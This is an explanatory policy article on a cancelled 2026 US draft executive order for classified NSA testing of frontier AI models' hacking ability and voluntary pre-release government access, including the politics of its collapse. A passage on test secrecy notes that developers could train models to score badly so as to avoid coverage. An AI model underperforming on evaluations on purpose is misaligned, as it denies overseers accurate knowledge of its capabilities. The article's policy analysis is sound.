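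The draft would have addressed the shortage of specialists through Tech Force, which places engineers and other technical workers in agencies for two years. The government started the program in late 2025, after almost 20,000 technology workers had left under Trump's cuts, and aimed to hire 1,000 people, possibly by the end of March. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted that the program had only ten employees in place by late May.

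That number is accurate but understates the programme's size. FedScoop reported that Tech Force had hired about 200 people, ten of whom had started work, and that its director expected more than 100 to have started by the end of June. Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, blamed the slow federal hiring process in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Pay was probably not the obstacle, since recruits were to earn $150,000 to $200,000, well above the usual government starting salary.

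Even at full size, Tech Force would have replaced only about one in twenty of the technology workers who had left, and not all of its recruits would have worked on security. The programme had added a cybersecurity track only in April. Clause 2(f) would have required the personnel office to "expand" hiring and placement for that track within 60 days, but it set no target, so a few extra posts would have satisfied it.

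### What would section 4 have changed for criminals?

Section 4 would have directed the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of three existing laws, and any others that applied, against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The three laws cover identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, which is fraud committed by electronic communication. The section would not have created any new offences, since only Congress can do that.

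One attack can violate all three laws. Suppose a criminal uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to break into a clinic's network and copy its patient records. The break-in violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Using the patients' identities to commit another crime can be identity fraud, and emailing false claims to their insurers can be wire fraud. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that these laws apply whether or not the criminal uses AI, so a prosecutor could have brought all of these charges before the draft existed.

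The section would therefore have affected which cases prosecutors chose to pursue. It gave them no extra money or staff and set no deadline or target. The Attorney General could have announced the same priority without an executive order.

The draft's effect on security researchers is harder to predict. They also use AI to look for ways into computer systems, sometimes without the owner's permission. Section 4 concerns illegal access, so it poses little risk to a researcher who scans a copy of a program on a private computer. Someone who tests a hospital's live network without permission could be at risk, even with good intentions. Since 2022 the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but K&L Gates notes that any administration can change that policy and that it does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions.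 The draft contained no exemption for such researchers, although the clearinghouse would have needed people willing to look for flaws and report them.

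## Which models would have been covered, and who would have decided?

Section 3(a) of the draft would have covered AI models whose "advanced cyber capabilities" passed a threshold in a secret government test. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have had 60 days to build the test, and the director of the NSA would have made the final decision on which models were covered. The draft contains no number, example or list that would have let an outsider predict that decision. Several reports said ONCD would be in charge of the work, but the draft mentions it only as an office for the others to consult.

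### How would a model have become "covered"?

The draft calls for a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Mythos on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. If the NSA had adopted that test and set the threshold at an average of 20 steps, Mythos, which averaged 22, would have been a covered frontier model, but the next best model, which averaged 16, would not. A threshold of 15 would have covered both. The agencies could also have chosen other tasks, combined several tests or relied partly on judgement.

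The government would probably have tested models more independently than before. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. The official said the government now felt ready to study the models on its own.

The draft does not specify whether "advanced" meant dangerous in itself or more capable than other models. With a fixed threshold, the scheme would have covered more models every few months as ordinary ones caught up. If officials had kept raising the threshold, a model as dangerous as Mythos would no longer have been covered once better ones appeared. The agencies would have had to "maintain" the process as well as develop it, so they could presumably have adjusted it either way.

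It is also unclear what the NSA director would have decided. The draft first directs the three departments to "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated" as covered. The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. The only determination mentioned before that is about the threshold, so the plainest reading is that the director would have set it. The consulting firm EY read the same wording in the signed order roughly this way, as the power to decide what counts as a covered model.

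Other people took the sentence to mean that the director would decide whether particular models were covered. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that a readout industry officials received on 19 May gave the NSA "final say on which systems are considered" covered. The text offers some support for this reading too. Clause 3(b)(i) would have let a developer ask the government whether a model under development was covered, and the draft names no official other than the director who could have answered.

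The difference would have mattered for a model that scored just below the threshold. If the director only set the threshold, that model would not have been covered, whatever the NSA thought of it. A director who designated models one by one might still have been able to include it. In practice, the NSA would probably have done both jobs, since it had the most experience with secret hacking tests.

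### What did the definition leave out?

On the day of the planned signing, Axios still described "lingering questions" about which models would take part. The full text would not have resolved them, because it sets no threshold for computing power or company size and contains no public test for which models are covered.

Earlier rules had set numerical thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The threshold measured the computing used to train a model, not what the model could do, although Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes it as a "capability threshold". California's law on frontier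 AI, SB 53, uses the same figure and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

Before training begins, a developer can calculate how much computing the model will need, and so whether a rule based on that total will apply. But the total is a poor guide to danger, because a small model with specialised training may be better at hacking than a much larger one built for conversation. The draft order instead targeted the ability that worried officials, though developers would not have known whether a model was covered until someone had tested it in finished or nearly finished form.

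The government could have tested models' hacking ability without keeping the tests secret or leaving the threshold undefined. The intelligence agencies already had a looser public definition of a frontier model, quoted in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It covers general-purpose systems near the cutting edge "as measured by widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or similar assessments. That definition is also vague, but anyone can look up the benchmark scores and argue about them.

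The draft would have tested "AI models", but a model's success at hacking also depends on the software around it. Uren relays an account by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of how it found about 270 flaws in Firefox with Mythos and other models. Mozilla stressed the importance of its harnesses, the programs that direct a model's work and filter its results. With them, it had found an impressive number of complex flaws even using older models. A model might therefore fall below the threshold in a simple test but exceed it once a skilled attacker had built the right tools. The draft does not specify whether the NSA should measure a model's performance in a simple test or with such tools.

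The definition also left out every danger outside computer security. A model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but was mediocre at hacking, would not have been covered. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models. Uren points out that AI companies worry about biological and chemical misuse, and that the NSA is not the agency with expertise in it. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards, made the same complaint about the signed order. In News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), Parikh urged Congress to make the scheme mandatory and extend it to "the full range of risks" from the most capable models.

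A reasonable defence of the narrow scope is that Mythos had created an urgent problem in computer security, and the rest of the draft was about fixing software and protecting networks. CAISI could still have tested models for other dangers under its existing agreements. But those agreements were also voluntary, and the draft did not strengthen them.

The draft also did not mention open models, which anyone can download and run. Under its wording, an open model with strong hacking capabilities could have been covered like any other. Axios reported in August that the White House had excluded open models from the framework it wrote under the signed order.

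### Who would have designed the test, and who would have decided?

The text that Gizmodo published divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who would have done it | Whom they had to consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the classified test | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology adviser; the director of NIST |
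| Make the "determination" about covered models | NSA director | National Cyber Director; the science and technology adviser; the CISA director; others from the Department of War "as appropriate" |
| Design the voluntary framework | The same three secretaries who build the test | The same officials as for the test |
| Tell a developer whether its model is covered | "The U.S. Government", with no agency named | Nobody named |

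The Treasury and NIST would help design the test, but the draft doesn't require the NSA director to consult either of them about the result. Press accounts tended to blur this distinction. CyberScoop counted NIST among the agencies that would help define which models were covered, which is true only of the design stage. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Treasury would "run the AI review program" with support from others. The draft lists the Treasury first among the departments but doesn't put it above the other two, and it gives the most important decision to the NSA.

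The NSA director would have had to consult the National Cyber Director and the other officials, but could have overruled all of them. The draft has no procedure for resolving disagreements, so an official who objected would have had to take the matter to the Secretary of War, who oversees the NSA, or to the White House.

### Was ONCD going to lead?

Several reports in the week of the cancelled signing described a much bigger role for ONCD than the draft gives it. The claim seems to have begun with a Daily Signal article on 20 May, in which Mitchell wrote that the order would give ONCD 60 days "to develop a framework on cybersecurity". A day later, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cited sources who said the order would have told Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Broadband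 Breakfast wrote on the same day that the draft would "apparently" have directed ONCD "and other agencies" to develop an evaluation process within 60 days. Its source may have been the New York Times, which the article mentions shortly before that sentence.

Reuters did not make the claim, though its reports may have made it easier to believe. In an article about ONCD's briefing for AI companies, Srivastava wrote that the order would empower "intelligence and other government agencies" to review models, but did not name ONCD as one of them. A fuller Reuters article by Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw (2026) listed Cairncross among four officials who had produced the order over the previous month. The others were Wiles, her deputy Walker Barrett, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Cairncross's role in writing the order did not mean that his office would carry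 it out. MediaPost's *White House Postpones AI Exec Order* did name the White House cyber office as a reviewer of models, alongside the Treasury and the NSA.

Mitchell's sources were clearly describing section 3. The 60-day deadline, the voluntary framework and the work with developers all match, and only the office in charge is different. The sources may have seen an earlier version that gave ONCD the job. The 19 May readout does not rule this out, because the reported part gave the NSA the final say over which models were covered without identifying who would write the framework. Or the sources may have assumed that the office giving the briefings would also do the work.

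The two accounts are closer in practice than on paper. The draft told the three departments to consult the White House chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", so Cairncross would have spoken for Wiles as well as for ONCD, and departments are reluctant to ignore the chief of staff. A White House spokeswoman told Mitchell that ONCD was in "constant communication with frontier labs", and the office could easily have organised and done the drafting. But the order would not have put ONCD in charge, and the NSA director could have overruled it on covered models.

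Events after the signing suggest that Cairncross had influence over testing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) named him among the officials who gave the order. The Standing, a small tracking site, is not a strong source, but a senator took the reports seriously enough to ask about them. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) is addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to the NSA. However, Axios reported in August that various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the reviews.

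### The fight between the spies and the Commerce Department

The draft's division of labour also resulted from a dispute over who should test AI models, which one person described to Zakrzewski and colleagues as a "knife fight". Earlier in May, Cairncross had proposed a new evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies. The Commerce Department already had CAISI, which began in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute and had since built up staff and equipment for testing.

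The Commerce Department announced CAISI's new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the page had disappeared by the following Monday. Uren, citing the Washington Post, attributes the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House. Nobody reported that the companies had withdrawn from the agreements.

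National security officials had a good case for involving the NSA. It employs some of the government's best hackers, and it can compare a model's attacks with secret methods that a civilian laboratory may never see. Several people told Defense One (2026) that the agency was already testing Mythos. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, he added that the Commerce Department should also take part.

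Commerce officials feared that companies would stop cooperating if spies ran the tests, and argued that other countries would see American safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The article is not reliable on the draft, since it describes a formal mandate for CAISI and reporting duties for companies, neither of which is in the published text. But the officials' arguments still make sense. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign computers, so it would have judged the danger of tools it also wanted to use. A foreign customer might reasonably wonder what else the agency had done with a model during the review.

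The companies' own preference is hard to establish. One person told Cai and colleagues that industry officials had pushed for the intelligence community to lead the reviews. Tech industry advocates told Freifeld and colleagues nearly the opposite, that they wanted CAISI in a leading role and that companies were willing to work with its scientists. Both reports could be accurate, because the industry includes companies that already sell to the Pentagon and companies that depend on foreign customers. A company could also want the NSA to handle classified hacking tests and CAISI to handle everything else. Still, the claim that industry wanted intelligence agencies in charge rests on one anonymous source and should not carry much weight.

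The security side won most of what it wanted in the draft, though not in the form Cairncross had proposed. The draft creates no new centre and does not mention the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA director makes the key decision. The Commerce Department's only role is through NIST, which is consulted, and CAISI has no role. The draft would not have stopped CAISI's testing, so companies could have ended up giving the same model to two parts of the government for different purposes.

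### Should the test have been secret?

Some secrecy was unavoidable. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain working attacks or flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing it would help criminals and could reveal which weaknesses in American networks worried the NSA most. A public test also soon loses its value, because developers can train their models on the questions. Here they might have trained a model to do badly, since a low score would have kept it out of the scheme.

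Outsiders would have had no guaranteed way to check a designation. The draft allowed agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could have shared nothing. It required no published explanation of the threshold and offered no appeal. Its closing section also said it gave no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that objected to a designation would have needed another legal basis to sue.

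Critics raised these objections in June about the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which repeats the draft's sentence on the NSA's determination word for word. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was too vague about how the government would choose models. A critic quoted in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* warned that an "opaque procedure" would let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked for political reasons. The draft gave the government no power to block models, so an administration would have had to use informal pressure.

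Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit often aligned with the tech industry, argued that the scheme was less voluntary than it looked. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Koopman wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. This is correct for a model already on sale, which the NSA could have bought and tested like any other customer. The argument is less convincing for an unreleased model, because the NSA could not have tested a model it did not have, and the draft gave it no power to demand a copy. The label would have created no legal duty for the developer, although customers might have cared about it.

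The agencies could have told the public more while keeping the test itself secret. Britain's AI Security Institute had published the results of its simulated attack without giving attackers a usable method, and the NSA could have described its threshold in similar terms. The draft classified the benchmarking process but did not expressly classify the threshold, so it did not forbid such a description. It left the choice to officials who rarely publish anything about how they measure hacking ability.

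## How would developers have shared models before release?

Under Section 3(b) of the draft, a developer could have taken three steps before releasing a powerful model to the public. It could have asked the government whether the model was covered, given federal agencies access to it for up to 90 days, and worked with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it next. The outline is about 100 words long, and officials would have had 60 days to turn it into a working framework.

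### Asking whether a model was covered

A developer would have started by "engaging" the government about a model still under development. The draft sets no deadline for the government to respond. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out the same gap in the signed order. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his remarks.

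A slow answer could have disrupted a launch. Suppose a company asks on 1 May about a model it wants to give to partners on 1 September, and the answer arrives on 15 July. That leaves 48 days, so the company has to give the government less time or postpone the launch, either of which the draft would have allowed.

Asking early has a different drawback. A model can change a great deal in its last months of development, so the government's answer might have applied to a version the company had since replaced.

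In September, three months after Trump signed the final order, Axios reported that people in the industry still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said the official definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be enough for a company whose staff talk to the White House every week, but not for a newcomer. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House showed the finished framework in advance to a selected group of technology companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers.

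### Giving the government access

The developer of a covered model could have given the government access to it, but the draft does not define "access". A company might have let officials send requests to a model that stayed on its own computers. Or it might have given them a copy of the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run it. Keeping the weights private is safer for the company, but giving the government a copy suits secret testing better, since the NSA would not want a company to see which attacks it tried.

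According to the text Gizmodo published, access would have been subject to "appropriate" requirements. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules would have stopped officials from revealing what they learned. Cybersecurity rules would have protected the model from outside thieves, and insider-risk rules would have protected it from dishonest employees. The draft also calls for limits on how the government could use a company's intellectual property. Those limits could have been very important because some officials wanted early access partly so that spy agencies could exploit the new tools. But the draft does not specify whether the NSA could have used a model in its own operations during the review.

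Theft was a serious concern. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST, since a model that refuses to attack anything is hard to test. A hostile government would want those versions too. Several federal officials had publicly questioned early access because of the risk of theft, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. A company whose model leaked from a government computer would have needed a separate contract to claim compensation, because the order's closing section creates no enforceable rights.

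The framework that officials completed in August, under the signed order, supplied some of the missing detail. Axios reported that it would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff, though it could also mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the review would restrict a company's internal use of its newest model, which could hurt a company that relies on its models to write code.

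### When would the 90 days have begun?

In the draft, 90 days is the maximum, so a developer could have offered a week, and the period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often described this incorrectly. The early Axios phrase, "at least 90 days before public release", is wrong on both points.

Other outlets, including CyberScoop and ITPro in *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, also counted the time back from the public release. The Washington Times, which had the published text of the order, correctly reported that the government would see a model "ahead of release to partners, let alone the general public".

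Suppose the framework is already running, and a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October.

| Length and end of the government's access | Access begins | Days before public release |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days before partner release (the draft) | 3 June at the earliest | 120 |
| At least 90 days before public release (Axios) | 3 July at the latest | 90 or more |
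| Up to 30 days before partner release (the signed order) | 2 August at the earliest | 60 |
| 14 days before partner release (the length some companies wanted) | 18 August | 44 |

The early reports overstated the request by saying "at least". They also counted from the public release, which understated how early the government's access could begin, by 30 days in this example. The size of that gap depends on how long partners have the model before the public does, which the draft did not specify.

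The draft also has no clear rule for a company that skips the partner stage and releases its model straight to the public, because there would be no partner release to count back from. The sensible reading is that the 90 days would end at the public release, but the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that even the signed order leaves "other trusted partners" undefined. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as a trusted partner too.

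Starting 120 days before public release would often have meant testing an unfinished model. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* calls 90 days "more than an entire product cycle". Axios reported that officials briefing companies in August encouraged them to submit models as close to public release as possible. That is good advice for getting accurate test results, but it would have been hard to follow while also using the full 90 days.

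### What was early access for?

The main purpose was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers could use the same model. Suppose one of the partners in the example is a water utility. From 1 September it can use the model to search its own network for weaknesses. It has until 1 October to fix them, when the model goes on sale to everyone, including people who might use it to attack the utility.

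The utility's head start is 30 days, not 90, because the draft gives up to 90 days of access only to the government. It offers partners "early access" without specifying a length, so a developer could have given them only two days. Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane*, which argues for more early access, mistakenly describes the draft as offering up to 90 days to both agencies and infrastructure defenders.

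The long government stage therefore fits poorly with the aim of helping hospitals and utilities. If the model is ready on 3 June, the utility waits three months while officials study it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed the order, asked what the intelligence agencies would do even in 30 days to make a model safer. Part of the answer is that agencies have their own networks to repair and could have passed the flaws they found to the clearinghouse during the review. But the draft wouldn't have required them to share those flaws, and an agency can't search a utility's private network on the utility's behalf.

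A longer head start would not have been enough either. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares it to quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic, which bought time to make and distribute vaccines but did not cure anyone. The paper argues that because repairs already lag behind discoveries, defenders will waste the extra time unless someone sorts the findings and gets the repairs to those who need them. A small utility might spend its 30 days reading a list of 400 possible flaws without knowing which ten to fix.

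### Who would have chosen the trusted partners?

The developer and the government would have chosen the partners together. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the partners "government-selected", but under both the draft and the signed order, developers may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select" them. Neither text has a rule for disagreements. Because the scheme was voluntary, a developer could presumably have given its model to a customer that officials disliked, although it might have been reluctant to annoy them.

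The obvious objection is that early access could favour some companies over others. Suppose one security company gets the model on 1 September and its rival gets it on 1 October. The first has an extra month to build a product with it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft overall, conceded that choosing partners "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers", and that the firms left out could be less prepared for new attacks. Two weeks before the planned signing, Wiles had promised that the administration would not pick winners and losers.

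The choice of partners could also have been political. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anyone planned this. The draft gives partners two purposes, "secure innovation" and the security of critical infrastructure, but almost any company could claim to promote the first. Officials would not have had to publish the list of partners or explain it.

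Leaving the choice to companies also has problems. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology policy programme, argues that no single company can see the full range of technology that critical infrastructure depends on. An AI developer knows its own customers well, but it may not know of a firm whose software controls many of the country's pumping stations, while CISA might. Aspen Digital also warns that a company's unexplained choices can favour some customers over others, just as an official's can.

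The government was already influencing who got early access to models before the draft had any force. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, officials had vetoed some proposals to give more organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The draft would have formally recognised this influence and given it a stated purpose that critics could have cited. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would have helped more, and would have revealed little of use to attackers.

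### How heavy would the burden have been?

Chilson noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. If all six had been covered, 90-day reviews at that rate would have meant about six models under review at once, 30-day reviews about two, and 14-day reviews about one.

These figures are upper estimates. The NSA would have decided which models were covered, and it might have left out most minor updates. Companies could also have offered less than the full period.

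The calculation also measures only part of the burden. A shorter period would mainly reduce how many valuable models the government has to keep secure at the same time. At Chilson's rate, about 24 models a year would still need testing, and testers would have to work faster or test each one less thoroughly.

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review so many models. The draft does not give CAISI the job, but CAISI's record is the best available guide to how many reviews a government team can handle. It had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026. If they began around the time of its first agreements, in August 2024, it averaged about two a month, close to the rate at which Chilson's six models appeared. But some of those evaluations may have covered models already on sale, and a basic test takes far less work than a thorough search for new ways to attack a power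 grid.

Companies cared more about delay. CNN's Gold and Holmes reported that some wanted a period of about 14 days. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that a few weeks matter because developers earn back the cost of a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, and "every week of delay" cuts into that period. Ball wrote this in late June about release restrictions in general, but the argument also applies to the draft. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that takes part may also launch later than a rival that does not.

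A 90-day review would sometimes have delayed a release by less than 90 days, because developers test their own models before release anyway and the government could have worked alongside them. If the company in the example needed until the middle of August to finish its own safety tests, a review that began on 3 June would have delayed its release by about two weeks. A 14-day review might not have delayed it at all. The delay would have been longest for a company that could start selling a model within days of finishing it, and that company would also have had the least time for its own safety tests.

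### What did CAISI's agreements already provide?

Even without the order, the government could see models before release through agreements with developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so CAISI could test unreleased models from five leading American developers.

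The agreements covered much of what the draft proposed. NIST's announcement describes testing before and after release, testing in classified settings, and a task force through which experts from other agencies could take part. The NSA could therefore have seen some models through CAISI. The agreements also covered dangers other than hacking.

The draft would have created a common framework in place of separate agreements, limited how long the government could have access, and given officials a role in choosing early customers. The Commerce Secretary had named CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but the draft does not explain how the new framework would have affected that role.

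CAISI's position was uncertain by then. The Commerce Department had taken the May announcement off its website, though The Next Web said this did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. The announcement appears on NIST's website, so the removal looks more like a dispute over publicity than a cancellation.

CAISI's larger problem was its leadership. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July. According to Axios, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head after less than three weeks in his own job. Companies would have had reason to wonder which agency would still be testing their models a year later.

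### What if a model proved dangerous?

The draft does not specify what happens if a review finds a dangerous capability, as Mitchell's sources had predicted. Suppose that on 20 July, halfway through the review in the example, the NSA finds that the model can shut down a power company's control systems without human help. Officials could ask the developer to wait, add safeguards, or limit the model to a few partners while the power company makes repairs, but the developer could refuse and release the model on schedule.

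This was partly deliberate. A former federal official told CyberScoop that the White House did not see its job as telling companies "don't develop AI that can do X". A power to block dangerous models would also have been very close to the licensing that the draft disclaimed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* argues that it will be hard to build a model that cannot hack but that customers still want to buy, because defenders and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. Sending a dangerous model back for correction may therefore achieve little. Delay is more useful because it gives defenders time to patch, but the draft did not require a delay or specify when officials should ask for one.

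The draft's closing section preserved the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the final order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The draft contained nothing that would have helped a developer anticipate or avoid this.

### Could allied governments have tested the models too?

An industry source speaking to Axios on the day of the cancelled signing asked whether giving a model to the U.S. government for up to 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with U.S. allies during that time. Britain's AI Security Institute already tested American models.

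The draft doesn't forbid it. But if the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", in the example it would have to wait until 1 September, three months after the Americans. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that the same problem could affect private testers such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the security teams of large software companies. If an outside tester is not a "partner", the draft does not restrict the company's dealings with it. The confidentiality rules might have done so, but no one had written them yet.

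A delay could have made the American review worse, because a second team with different methods may catch what the first one misses. The British institute had published a detailed test of Mythos within days of its announcement. Limiting access does reduce the risk of theft, since every additional copy of an unreleased model could be stolen. But that risk is a reason to choose testers carefully, and allied governments seem to be among the safer choices.

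In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the points that nobody outside the process could settle.

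### How would open models have fitted?

The draft doesn't mention open models, but a developer could still follow its three steps when releasing one. For example, it could give the model to the government on 3 June and to partners on 1 September, then publish the weights on 1 October. Testing before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can still add safeguards or cut off a customer if someone finds a new danger.

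The August framework nevertheless left open models out, and according to Axios it stated that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. Nolan writes that this could help their developers by sparing them a review that might slow them down as they try to catch up with the leading companies. It could also hurt them, because customers may come to prefer closed models they see as government-approved. Companies that publish weights were not sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

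Excluding open models also left out the Chinese ones that worried Washington most, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including open models would hardly have changed this, since Chinese companies had little reason to volunteer their unreleased work to the NSA. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems. A review of American models could give defenders a head start of a few weeks or months, but it would end when someone published an open model equally good at hacking.

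## Why did Trump not sign the draft?

Trump said parts of the draft might get in the way of the US lead over China in AI, but he did not say which parts. Anonymous officials blamed a phone call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar until late March. The 90-day review was probably the main obstacle, since twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the period to 30 days.

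### What Trump said

When reporters asked about the postponement at an unrelated Oval Office event on 21 May, Trump said the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He also said that AI was creating jobs and that the order "could have been a blocker". WDEF's *Trump says he's postponing AI executive order* noted that it was unclear which provisions he meant.

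The administration had been thinking about China for weeks. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a tech industry source who suggested that officials might wait for Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping before making final decisions on AI. Trump took technology executives to that summit, a week before the planned signing.

The day after the cancellation, Politico asked Trump whether any technology executives had complained about the order. He replied, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself" (Burns, Miller and Haslett, *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*). His answer is the best evidence from a named speaker that other people's objections reached him, although he did not say they led to his decision.

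### The call from Sacks

Earlier that week, before Sacks opposed the order, three officials involved in drafting it briefed him on its contents: Kratsios, the science adviser; Cairncross, the National Cyber Director; and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. Sacks told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review period, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post report.

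He began raising concerns on Wednesday night, a senior White House official told Cai and colleagues. Officials were still arguing late that night about how much the order would burden the industry. On Thursday morning Sacks called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody", the official said, and "derailed it". The invited companies heard that morning that the ceremony was off, according to The Hill's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026).

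Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, and that reviews would slow them down in the race with China. He also warned that the reviews could hold up small updates to existing models, and that a future administration could abuse the system or make it compulsory. Officials who had worked on the order replied that 90 days was a maximum, that the order would not delay minor updates, and that it would not bind a future president.

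The reply about updates was weaker than it sounds because the draft did not exempt minor updates. A developer would have had to rely on the NSA to exclude them or decline the review.

Sacks had criticized government review for some time. The Standard quotes a podcast from earlier in May in which he said that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He accepted that Mythos was a real danger, but accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using it to build a permanent bureaucracy. He was talking about compulsory approval, which the draft did not contain, and that may be why officials thought he would accept the draft.

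The account of the call comes from anonymous sources, and officials who had worked on the order had a reason to blame an outsider for its collapse. But three people told Politico about Sacks's intervention, and the Post's sources gave much the same account. Sacks did not respond to Politico. He later wrote in a public post, reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), that he had taken part in discussions of the order.

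### Did Musk and Zuckerberg change Trump's mind?

Several outlets also credited Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Semafor reported that the two men and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Axios reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would have been early enough to affect the decision.

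Musk called the Post's version of this story false. He wrote on X that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta likewise said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. Both had an interest in denying that they had stopped a security measure. The Daily Record's *Trump delays executive order on AI oversight hours before planned signing* (2026) also reports that the White House had briefed xAI that week. It would therefore be a little surprising if Musk did not know what was in the order, though his staff may not have told him.

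The Post's reporting partly supports the denials. The article opens by saying the calls helped change Trump's mind, but one of its sources said the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone the ceremony. According to that source, Trump then told his staff that the order could not move forward. If this source is right, the two men did not stop the ceremony, though they may have made Trump less willing to reschedule it soon.

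The Post also pointed out that Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies are important political donors. None of its sources said that money came up in the calls.

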